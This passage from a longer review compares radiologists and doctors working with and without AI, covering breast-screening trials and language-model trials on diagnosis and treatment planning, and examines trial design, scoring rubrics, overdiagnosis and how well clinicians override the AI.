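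The study gives some evidence that the AI and radiologists can each correct the other's mistakes. The AI's warnings led radiologists to reconsider mammograms they had been ready to clear, and 204 women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also overrode the AI's "normal" label and recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. The AI had missed these 20 cancers in the group where it was supposed to be safest, and radiologists found about one for every 95 women they recalled.

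### Screening without a human reader

If so few cancers are among the mammograms with the lowest scores, a programme could leave those to the AI entirely. Researchers first estimated the risk from old data. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports that in a 2020 Stockholm study, radiologists would have missed none of the cancers found at screening if they had skipped the 60% of mammograms with the lowest scores, 0.3% if they had skipped 70%, and 2.6% if they had skipped 80%. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a newer Norwegian estimate from 30,724 examinations, in which cutting human reading by about 70% would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

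A Spanish trial called AITIC, published in 2026, tested the idea prospectively. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI scored the examinations of 31,301 women in Córdoba from 1 to 10 and cleared those with scores of 1 to 7. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Separately, two radiologists without AI read every examination, so no woman depended on the AI's clearance.

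| | Double reading | AI clears low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% fewer readings, but recalls rose by more than the researchers had agreed to accept. Clearing examinations without a radiologist reading them can only miss cancers, so the net gain must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support.

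Ordinary double reading found 11 cancers among the 19,917 examinations that the AI would have cleared, or 5.6% of all the cancers that double reading found. That miss rate is considerably worse than estimates from old data suggested for a similar share of examinations. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, which build a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, so the AI may be safer on standard mammograms. Radiologists had to make nearly 40,000 readings to find those 11 cancers, and in a programme with long waiting times, the same effort might save more lives elsewhere.

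A person might also be needed to consider information that isn't in the current mammogram. In MASAI's screening programme, a woman who reports a lump can be recalled even if her mammogram isn't clearly suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues say that any AI-only reading should first take account of symptoms, medical history and earlier mammograms. Earlier mammograms may matter less than radiologists expect, since adding them made no significant difference to the AI's accuracy in the Norwegian study.

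The largest trials now under way are testing more cautious uses of AI. Britain's EDITH trial, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, is testing AI as a replacement for the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Another trial, with a planned 400,000 participants, compares radiologists who see an AI report with radiologists who don't (BiotechHunter, *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*). Neither design tests whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI. That question is most pressing in the United States, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, as Topol points out. A programme there has no second reader to replace, so it could save readings only by letting some mammograms through without a radiologist reading them.

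### Whether finding more cancers helps

In every result above, a detected cancer counts as a success. But some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Nobody can identify overdiagnosis in an individual patient, and published estimates of its share of screen-detected cancers range from 1% to 54%. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* describes a study of the NHS programme that puts it at 3.7%. The New Statesman (2025), however, argues that screening already does net harm, with three women overdiagnosed for each death avoided, and that an AI which finds more cancers could make this worse.

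MASAI's results make the concern reasonable. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. If all of them would otherwise have appeared before the next round, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer (82 against 93). Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a difference of 65 that would be unusual if chance were the only cause. The extra 65 may be cancers that the AI helped to find years early, which could save lives, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The next screening round could help to distinguish the two, because if the AI helped to find cancers early, the AI group should then have fewer new cancers than the control group.

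The same problem affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Gommers and colleagues calculated sensitivity as the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening caught, so each overdiagnosed cancer raises it. Even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%.

Some evidence suggests that the additional cancers were worth finding. An expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and it takes this as a sign of real benefit. Dangerous cancers caught early fit that description, but slow-growing invasive tumours can too. The interval cancers are more persuasive evidence of benefit. The AI group had fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though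 both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The AITIC results are more worrying, because the AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue, but only 10% more invasive ones.

A critique published by the European Society of Radiology argues that trials should stop using the number of cancers found as their main measure and instead track advanced and interval cancers over at least two screening rounds. This would also test human oversight better, because a radiologist who overrules an AI's suspicion of a harmless tumour spares a woman unnecessary treatment, but that decision looks like a miss in a count of cancers found.

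## Diagnosis from written cases: doctors with language models

A radiologist reading a mammogram looks for one disease, but a doctor who meets a new patient may have to choose between hundreds, explain which findings count for and against the most likely ones, and decide what to test next. Researchers usually study this work with vignettes, written patient cases that give the history, examination findings and early test results. A language model can read the same text as a doctor and answer in the same form, so the two are easy to compare.

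### The 2024 trial

The best-known comparison comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They recruited 50 US doctors, mostly in internal medicine, of whom 26 were fully trained and 24 were still in specialist training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and together they completed 244.

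The vignettes described real patients and came from a set of 105 used in a 1994 study of diagnostic software. They remain unpublished, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each one. They then named the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing who had written it. Each possible diagnosis could earn five points: one for being plausible, two for the supporting findings and two for the opposing ones. The other four points were for the most likely diagnosis and the next steps.

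The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have helped a little but probably didn't help much. In rubric points, doctors with GPT-4 scored half a point higher than doctors without it and three points lower than GPT-4 alone.

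### How well the headline holds up

The finding that AI alone had beaten doctors with AI was widely reported, but that part of the study was much smaller than the main trial. Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the six vignettes three times each, which produced 18 answers. Repeating a case helps measure how much the model's answers vary from run to run, but provides very little evidence of how the model would do on a new case.

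The reported 16-point advantage of GPT-4 alone, with an interval from 2 to 30, is over the doctors who did not have GPT-4. The paper describes GPT-4 as significantly better than both groups, but it gives a statistical test only for the comparison with that group. A later analysis of the same scores, by researchers testing a newer model, implies a lead of about 14 points over the doctors who had GPT-4. If the interval were equally wide, it would run from about zero to 28. GPT-4 alone was probably better than the doctors who had it on these cases, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

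This comparison is more reliable than readers might assume from its "exploratory" label. The researchers couldn't have picked a prompt to suit the results, because they mixed GPT-4's answers with the doctors' for blind grading before anyone had analysed the scores.

The difference in prompting is a more complicated objection. The researchers refined their prompt over several attempts, following published advice. The doctors got a chat window and no training, and 9 of the 25 had used a language model at most once before. The comparison is still fair for a hospital choosing between AI alone and doctors with AI, since a hospital relying on AI alone would presumably write a good prompt. But many of the doctors may never have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%. They may have asked poor questions, or received good answers and ignored them, and it's impossible to tell which from the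 scores. The override condition therefore can't be applied here, because it assumes that the person reviews the answers the AI gave on its own. And if the researchers refined their prompt on the same six cases, the 92% is somewhat inflated.

The most serious problem is the rubric, which gave 12 of its 19 points for listing findings for and against three diagnoses. GPT-4 can list these exhaustively in seconds. A doctor with nine or ten minutes per case may well omit an obvious finding against an unlikely disease, and lose marks without having misjudged the patient. On the final diagnosis, which carried few points, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right (interval 0.9 to 4.0). GPT-4 may therefore have helped them with the most important part of the task, but the trial was too small to establish this.

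This objection weakens the claim that GPT-4 was a much better diagnostician than the doctors. It explains less well why the doctors with GPT-4 also scored below it, because they had a tool that could have filled in the same boxes for them, yet they scored only slightly higher than the doctors without it. The trial is still good evidence that giving doctors a chatbot without training them to use it doesn't bring their written reasoning up to the chatbot's standard.

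### Separate answers and a comparison

Several of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for doctors to work with the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same six vignettes and rubric with 70 doctors. They gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions. The doctors only had to paste in the vignette, so the quality of the advice no longer depended on their skill at prompting.

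The AI produced five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then produce a table showing where its answers and the doctor's agreed and differed, with a short criticism of each diagnosis. The doctor could also discuss the case with it before giving a final answer. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis first, and the other 43 wrote down their own answers before consulting it.

Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference.

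There was no separate control group. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI afterwards. They may have tried less hard on those answers because they knew help was coming, and they then got a second look at the case as well as the AI's advice. Either could make the AI's benefit look larger than it was. But the doctors without GPT-4 in the 2024 trial scored almost the same on these vignettes, so the baseline doesn't look artificially low.

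#### Three scores for the AI alone

The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and 89.5% in the discussion. These figures seem to describe the same 30 answers, five for each vignette. The 89.5% is the median, or 17 of the 19 points. The 87% appears to be the mean, and the 90% is most likely the median rounded up. The doctors' scores of 85%, 82% and 75% are means, so they should be compared with the 87%. On that basis, the AI scored 2 percentage points higher than the 85% group and 5 higher than the 82% group, while the abstract suggests gaps of 5 and 8.

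Everett and colleagues report that the AI alone was not significantly different from the teams (P = 0.20). A small sample can fail to detect a real difference, so this result doesn't show that they were equal. Suppose that scores vary about as much as Goh and colleagues assumed when they planned their trial, with a standard deviation of 16 points. With 30 answers from the AI and 108 from the doctors who saw its analysis first, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 or 7 points either way. The data would be consistent with anything from the AI being 8 points better than the team to the team being 4 points better than the AI. To show that they were equal, the study would have needed to set a margin in advance, as MASAI did for interval cancers.

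The grading method may also have lowered the AI's score. The graders counted only the first three of the seven next steps it suggested, and nobody had told it to put the best ones first. The doctors could choose from all seven.

#### Answers that got worse

Among the doctors who answered first, the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 of 146 cases after they consulted the AI and got worse in 12 (8%). Eleven of those 12 answers fell by only one point out of four, while 13 of the improved answers rose by three or four.

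These changes are measured from the doctor's first answer, not the AI's, so the 8% isn't the s of the override condition. It does show that the AI's advice sometimes replaced a better idea the doctor already had, even in a system designed to encourage critical thinking.

The AI also tended to repeat what the doctor had already written. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the doctors pasted in the vignette and their answers together. In 14 of the 29 cases that Everett and colleagues checked (48%), the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI had seen only the vignette, its list included all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses in 1 of 29 cases.

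A doctor who sees the AI give the same three diagnoses will feel more confident. But if the AI has partly copied the doctor's answers, its agreement adds little evidence, and the doctor makes the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one shadow on an X-ray twice. The sample covered only two vignettes and doesn't show how much the copying affected the scores. To avoid the problem, the AI could analyse the case in a separate conversation that doesn't include the doctor's answers.

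Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2024 trial. That is plausible, because the doctors' unaided scores and the AI's own scores were similar in both studies. But the studies used different volunteers, recruited a year apart, and the later group knew the technology better. Only 6 of its 70 doctors had never used generative AI.

### Kidney disease and rare diseases

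Two trials published in 2026 used harder cases. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists and most of them in France. They worked through up to ten complex cases, and an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the three diagnoses they listed. One group gave a first answer, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise.

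Participants without AI were right in 37.2% of cases, participants with AI in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. Participants could stop before the tenth case, so the doctors and GPT-5 may not have faced exactly the same mix of cases, but this is unlikely to explain the gap of almost 20 points between GPT-5 alone and participants with AI.

Random assignment should have made the groups similar, but the AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% in the group that never saw AI. Some of the difference may be chance, and some may come from people making less effort when they know they'll get a second try. Either way, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates the AI's benefit. The 20-point difference between the AI group's final answers and the control group's answers is a better estimate. Even that may be too high, because the control group had no reference sources,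 unlike the doctors in the 2024 trial.

The team fell short of the AI because participants often turned down correct advice. In 178 cases, the participant started wrong and GPT-5 was right. Participants switched to the right answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93, more than half. GPT-5's wrong suggestions led them to abandon only one of the 69 answers they had started with right. This is underreliance again, as with the radiologists who read knee scans.

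In the other trial, reported in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested RaDaR, a model they had trained on rare diseases. Patients with these diseases wait years for a diagnosis on average, partly because few doctors have ever seen a case. Of 84 Chinese doctors, 76 finished the trial. Each diagnosed five cases from a Beijing hospital's records, first unaided and then with either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. They were right 28.0% of the time with the internet alone and 49.4% of the time with both.

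The researchers did not score RaDaR by itself on the trial's 50 cases. On a larger set of 211 records from the same hospital, its five suggestions included the right disease 66.9% of the time. That figure can't be used as an AI-alone score for the trial, because the larger set may have been easier or harder and because graders in the trial accepted closely related diagnoses, while the test on the records did not. The trial therefore shows that doctors did better with RaDaR than without it, but not whether they did better than RaDaR alone.

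When doctors with RaDaR got a case wrong, they were confident or very confident 65.9% of the time, compared with 27.1% for doctors who had only the internet. As a side effect, RaDaR seems to have removed some of the doubt that might lead a doctor to order another test or ask a colleague.

An older experiment by McDuff and colleagues (2025) involved 20 doctors and 302 difficult published cases. It counted an answer as right if the diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of ten. The study is included in a comparison table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature Medicine*.

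| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | Median rubric score |
| Everett, 2026 | GPT-4 with standing instructions | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% | Mean rubric score |
| McDuff, 2025 | PaLM 2, adapted by Google | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | Right diagnosis in top ten |
| Bentegeac, 2026 | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Right diagnosis in top three |
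| Chen, 2026 | RaDaR | 28.0% | 49.4% | Not scored on the trial's cases | Right or closely related diagnosis |

The AI alone scored higher than the team in all four trials where it was scored, though its lead in the second was small enough to be due to chance. The benefit to doctors varied far more, from 2 points to more than 20. Training may explain part of this variation. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors took a course on AI before using it. With AI, they scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it.

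### A newer model against doctors

OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better than GPT-4 on several kinds of case. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments with them. In one, the preview version of o1 had a median score of 97% on the six vignettes from the 2024 trial, and the researchers compared this with the doctors' scores from that trial.

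The researchers ran o1 only once on each case, so its 97% score is limited evidence that a doctor would have almost nothing to add. Its estimated lead over doctors with GPT-4 was 18.6 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 39.3, so the difference was not statistically significant. Those doctors scored 76% with GPT-4, the older model, and might have scored much higher with o1.

The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors and o1 each read the text of the records at three stages and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists and could almost never tell which came from the AI.

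| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Nobody worked with o1 in any of these experiments. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their study "reflects only model performance", so the scores don't show how well a team would do. o1 identified the diagnosis on arrival in 51 of the 76 patients, and the first doctor did so in 42. If the doctor's 42 were all among o1's 51, the doctor could not have corrected any of o1's mistakes. If the doctor had instead correctly diagnosed all 25 of the patients that o1 missed, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right every time. The totals fit both possibilities and everything in between. Even a case-by-case count would show only how well a team could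 do, not whether a real doctor knows when to overrule o1.

The first doctor trailed o1 by 12 points when patients arrived and by 3 at admission, when more information was available. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science*, argues that the AI's advantage is greatest when there is little information and fades with a full workup. The second doctor's results fit this argument less well, because that gap narrowed only from 17 points to 12. The letter also treats o1 and the first doctor as equivalent at admission because the difference was not significant, but a sample of 76 patients is too small to establish equivalence.

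Journalists overstated the findings in the other direction. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release that said the AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The doctors and the AI were giving second opinions on records, not treating patients. The researchers became more careful. Their preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), described superhuman performance in every experiment. The published paper dropped the word "superhuman" and listed tasks on which o1 had not clearly improved on earlier models, including the six vignettes and recognizing diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

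### What a written case tests

Some of the AI's lead in these studies comes from how researchers score written answers. In several of the o1 experiments, a list of diagnoses earned full marks if the right one was anywhere on it. allenlimd points out that on 101 published cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and somewhere in its top ten 81.2% of the time. In another case, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below full marks, because the scoring had no penalty for unnecessary tests. A real patient would have had to go through them. (The most widely quoted o1 result, 89% against 34%, comes from a similar rubric for treatment decisions.)

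A fairer rubric would take marks off for unnecessary tests. That would probably narrow the gap between doctors and AI, but it wouldn't remove it, because GPT-5 outscored the kidney specialists even though everyone gave lists of three.

The other objection is that a clinician has already done part of the diagnostic work by the time a case is written. They have noticed that the patient is short of breath, asked about the holiday in Thailand, felt the abdomen and decided which details to record. "AI alone" in these trials therefore means an AI that starts from a human's summary. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to conclude that language models should diagnose without a doctor.

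The need to collect information from patients is a good reason to keep clinicians involved in examining them. It's a weaker reason to let them make the final diagnosis, because a doctor could collect the information and leave the conclusion to the AI. The case for letting the doctor overrule the AI is stronger when the doctor knows something that isn't in the written record, such as how ill the patient looks. Written cases leave out this kind of knowledge, so they probably understate how well a doctor and an AI could diagnose real patients together.

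It is unclear how much of the AI's lead would remain in ordinary practice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review by S. F. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. But such a review inevitably includes many older models, and some newer systems gather the information themselves. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two examples. In one, by Tu and colleagues (2025), an AI interviewed actors playing patients by text chat, and its first choice of diagnosis was right 78% of the time, compared with 66% for family doctors who did the same. The doctors were not used to consulting by text, which probably held them back.

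In the second, Ferber and colleagues (2026) had an AI work through emergency cases in a simulated hospital record system, where it had to request information and tests. The AI reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for doctors. However, the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know what was wrong.

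## Treatment and follow-up decisions: doctors with language models

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but there are often several acceptable ways to treat the same patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital patient whose scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the upper part of a lung, which has a high chance of being cancer. The next step depends on the patient. A doctor might order a biopsy at once for someone who is unlikely to come back, or schedule one for later if the hospital reliably follows up with its patients. Someone who dreads an invasive procedure might have a different kind of scan first, and someone with a short time to live might only need repeat scans.

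Doctors can harm patients by failing to act. A doctor may diagnose the right disease but forget to order an urgent test or to tell the patient which symptoms mean they should come back. Researchers who score treatment decisions therefore have to count omissions as well as mistakes, and decide how much each omission matters.

### The 2025 trial of GPT-4

Several researchers from the 2024 diagnostic trial also ran this one. They recruited 92 US doctors, about three-quarters of them fully trained, and gave half of them GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to five written cases. The doctors received the information in stages and couldn't change earlier answers. In one case, a 72-year-old develops an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. The doctor has to choose the first tests, decide about blood thinners and plan how to monitor the patient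 after discharge.

For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on a list of reasonable answers and the points each would earn. The lists were long, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that a doctor failed. Graders didn't know who had written each answer.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 35.7% | 11.5 minutes |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 43.0% | 13.4 minutes |
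| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% | Not reported |

After statistical adjustment, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 0.9 points higher than the doctors who used it, but the interval is wide (7.2 points lower to 9.0 points higher) because GPT-4 produced only 25 answers, five for each case. The doctors may have matched GPT-4 or trailed it by more than they gained from using it.

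### Why the assisted doctors caught up

In the diagnostic trial, GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, though it scored much higher on its own. One reason the result differs here is that the unassisted doctors' scores were closer to GPT-4's. The two trials used different scoring scales, but the gaps can be compared in standard deviations. GPT-4 alone outscored unassisted doctors by about one standard deviation in the diagnostic trial and by less than half of one here.

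The smaller gap explains at most part of the difference between the two trials' results, because the doctors also gained more from GPT-4 than those in the earlier trial did. Familiarity with language models may have helped. In the group with GPT-4, 9 of 46 doctors had used one at most once before, compared with 9 of 25 in the diagnostic trial. The 46 doctors also got basic instruction and live technical support, but no training in how to write good prompts. The trial can't show how much the familiarity or the support mattered, and some of the difference may be chance.

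The scoring also makes the tie weaker evidence of good judgment. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7 (interval 0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may go too far, since a doctor who adds a necessary test also writes a longer answer. A more serious problem is that a doctor could copy GPT-4's suggestions without judging them and lose no points for the bad ones. The scoring doesn't explain why the two trials differ, because the rubric in the diagnostic trial also rewarded thoroughness.

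Goh and colleagues had one reviewer rate the answers separately for potential harm. The reviewer saw a medium or high likelihood of harm in 12.7% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 and 14.3% from doctors without it. Severe potential harm was about equally common in the two groups (7.7% and 7.5%). GPT-4 helped doctors think of more good actions, but there is little sign that it made their plans safer.

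The tie also applies only to GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1's score of 89% on treatment decisions with a score of 34%, which matches the median for unassisted doctors in this trial. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median of 41%. Nobody has reported how the same doctors would have scored with o1, but their median would have had to more than double to match o1 alone.

### How NOHARM measures harm

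*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) deducted marks for harmful recommendations as well as omissions. Its 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors ask specialists for advice about a patient. Doctors altered details to protect patients' identities, and specialists approved each case and its recommended plan.

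In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion. She recovered and wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling that dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. Following that advice could have put her life at risk.

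To build the scoring lists, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad actions in every case and merged their suggestions into 4,249 possible actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. The ratings determine what counts as an error and how much weight it carries.

| Rating | What it means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out could cause severe harm | 24 |
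| 8 | Leaving it out could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain or balanced | None |
| 3 | Doing it could cause mild harm | 1 |
| 2 | Doing it could cause moderate harm | 8 |
| 1 | Doing it could cause severe harm | 24 |

An action counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed. Otherwise it dropped to the tier below.

The final score, a severity-weighted F1, combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that a plan includes, and precision is the share of the plan's actions that are appropriate, both counted by weight. F1 is a kind of average that stays low if either measure is low.

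Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions: one with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1, or 44 in total. A plan includes the most important action and the four minor ones, but leaves out the other two and adds an inappropriate action with a weight of 8. Its recall is 28/44, or 64%, its precision is 28/36, or 78%, and its F1 is 70%. A second plan makes the same inappropriate recommendation and includes every appropriate action except the most important one. It gets six of the seven right instead of five, but its F1 is only 56%. (The study's own scoring also deals with partly covered actions and with length, which this example ignores.)

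### How the AI systems did alone

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system.

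The clinical tools did better as a group than the best general-purpose models. The top score in AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) was 86.15%, for a product that AMBOSS sells.

These scores may somewhat overstate how well the AI systems perform. When the researchers entered a sample of the cases into clinical products by hand, as a doctor would, the products scored lower than they had in automated tests, although the two tests were run at different times. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the patient's medical history. The doctors in the study's trial saw only the original cases, so nobody knows whether such details would have distracted them less.

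### Doctors with GPT-5.4

For that trial, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 fully trained US generalists, who each wrote plans for six cases. In two cases they could use only conventional resources, in two they had GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and in two they could use any resource, including other AI tools. The researchers randomized the order. Because every doctor worked under all three conditions, differences in ability between doctors should mostly cancel out.

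The doctors wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI, but the improvement was modest, and they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone on the same cases. In most of the diagnostic trials, too, AI helped doctors, but the two together did not outperform AI alone.

This is partly because many doctors hardly used the AI. Some ignored it even when assigned to use it, and those who used it averaged only 1.8 messages per case. Plans were no better when doctors sent more messages. Doctors who used the AI scored well above those who didn't, but they chose whether to use it. Stronger doctors may have been keener to try it, or doctors may have skipped it on certain kinds of case. Comparing the assigned conditions is a more reliable guide to what happens when a hospital simply provides a chatbot.

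The scoring may also have been unfair to the doctors. A program graded the plans and often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it. The program's grades matched doctors' grades about as closely as doctors' grades matched each other. But a doctor writing for other doctors may leave out steps that any colleague would take for granted, while a language model tends to spell everything out. The instructions asked both doctors and AI systems for complete plans, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. And since language models suggested the possible actions, a doctor may have received no credit for a good idea that none of the models had suggested.

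The size of these effects is unknown. They could explain some of the doctors' shortfall. But they affected doctors both with and without AI, so they cast less doubt on the finding that AI assistance helped.

### Plans that no doctor wrote

The assisted doctors often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, which has the same effect as a harmful override. To calculate what would have happened if the doctors had accepted everything, Wu and colleagues added all the assistant's recommendations from the chat to each doctor's plan and scored the result. The combined plans scored higher than both the doctors' own plans and the assistant's advice.

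The researchers calculated this result after the trial and describe it as a sign of complementary strengths, but no doctor wrote or approved a combined plan. When doctors chose which suggestions to accept, they got the lower scores. The calculation replaces their choices with a rule to accept every suggestion, which a computer could follow without them.

This way of scoring also favours that rule. Adding actions to a plan can never lower its recall, and omissions caused most of the severe errors, so merging almost any two sensible plans would probably help. Adding a reader in breast screening had a similar built-in advantage. The NOHARM score does penalise harmful additions, so the gain wasn't guaranteed. But it ignores cost, and it doesn't count many wasteful tests as errors because they fall into the uncertain category. A combined plan could therefore score well even if it put the patient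 through many unnecessary tests.

The calculation does provide some evidence that the doctors had something to add. If their plans had contained nothing useful beyond the assistant's advice, the combined plans could not have scored higher than that advice. But this was the assistant's advice "as used", in conversations that were usually very short. A doctor who asks GPT-5.4 only about the dose of a drug will get an answer about the dose. The model might also have suggested the doctor's other actions if asked for a full plan.

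A test of complementarity would therefore compare the combined plans with the full plans that GPT-5.4 wrote alone from the same cases. A better test would be to give doctors those full plans, let them make changes and score the final plans, which would measure useful and harmful overrides directly.

### A second AI as the reviewer

Another way to catch an AI's omissions is to have an AI check the plan. Wu and colleagues had models revise their own plans, revise another model's plan, or merge several plans that other models had written independently. Some of these arrangements did better than the best single model. Plans revised by a different model scored an average of 2.6 percentage points higher than plans revised by the model that wrote them.

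The likely reason, as with dermatologists and image classifiers, is that different judges make different mistakes. A model that overlooked a test the first time is likely to overlook it again when it rereads its own plan. But which model wrote the final version mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work, and combining models without regard to their order or strength could produce worse plans than using a single model.

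If a second AI can also improve the first one's plans, a hospital has to ask whether a doctor adds more than the second AI would, or adds anything after both AIs have finished. A doctor could pass the ordinary test of complementarity and still add no more than a second AI would.

NOHARM doesn't show whether doctors or AI are better reviewers, because they had different tasks. The AI reviewers revised complete plans, while the doctors wrote their own plans and could consult a chatbot. The benchmark may also favour AI reviewers. Language models supplied its list of actions, so if every model tends to overlook the same step, that step may be missing from the list. A second AI is least likely to catch these shared omissions, so a doctor could be most useful in finding them.

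### A trial with real patients

All these scores are for written plans. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice improved the health of real patients. The trial took place in 2025 at 16 clinics run by the healthcare company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

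The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. It read what the officer entered in the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red light, with red for critical concerns. Because the tool responded without being asked, it avoided the problem of doctors never opening the chat window. Officers could still ignore its advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

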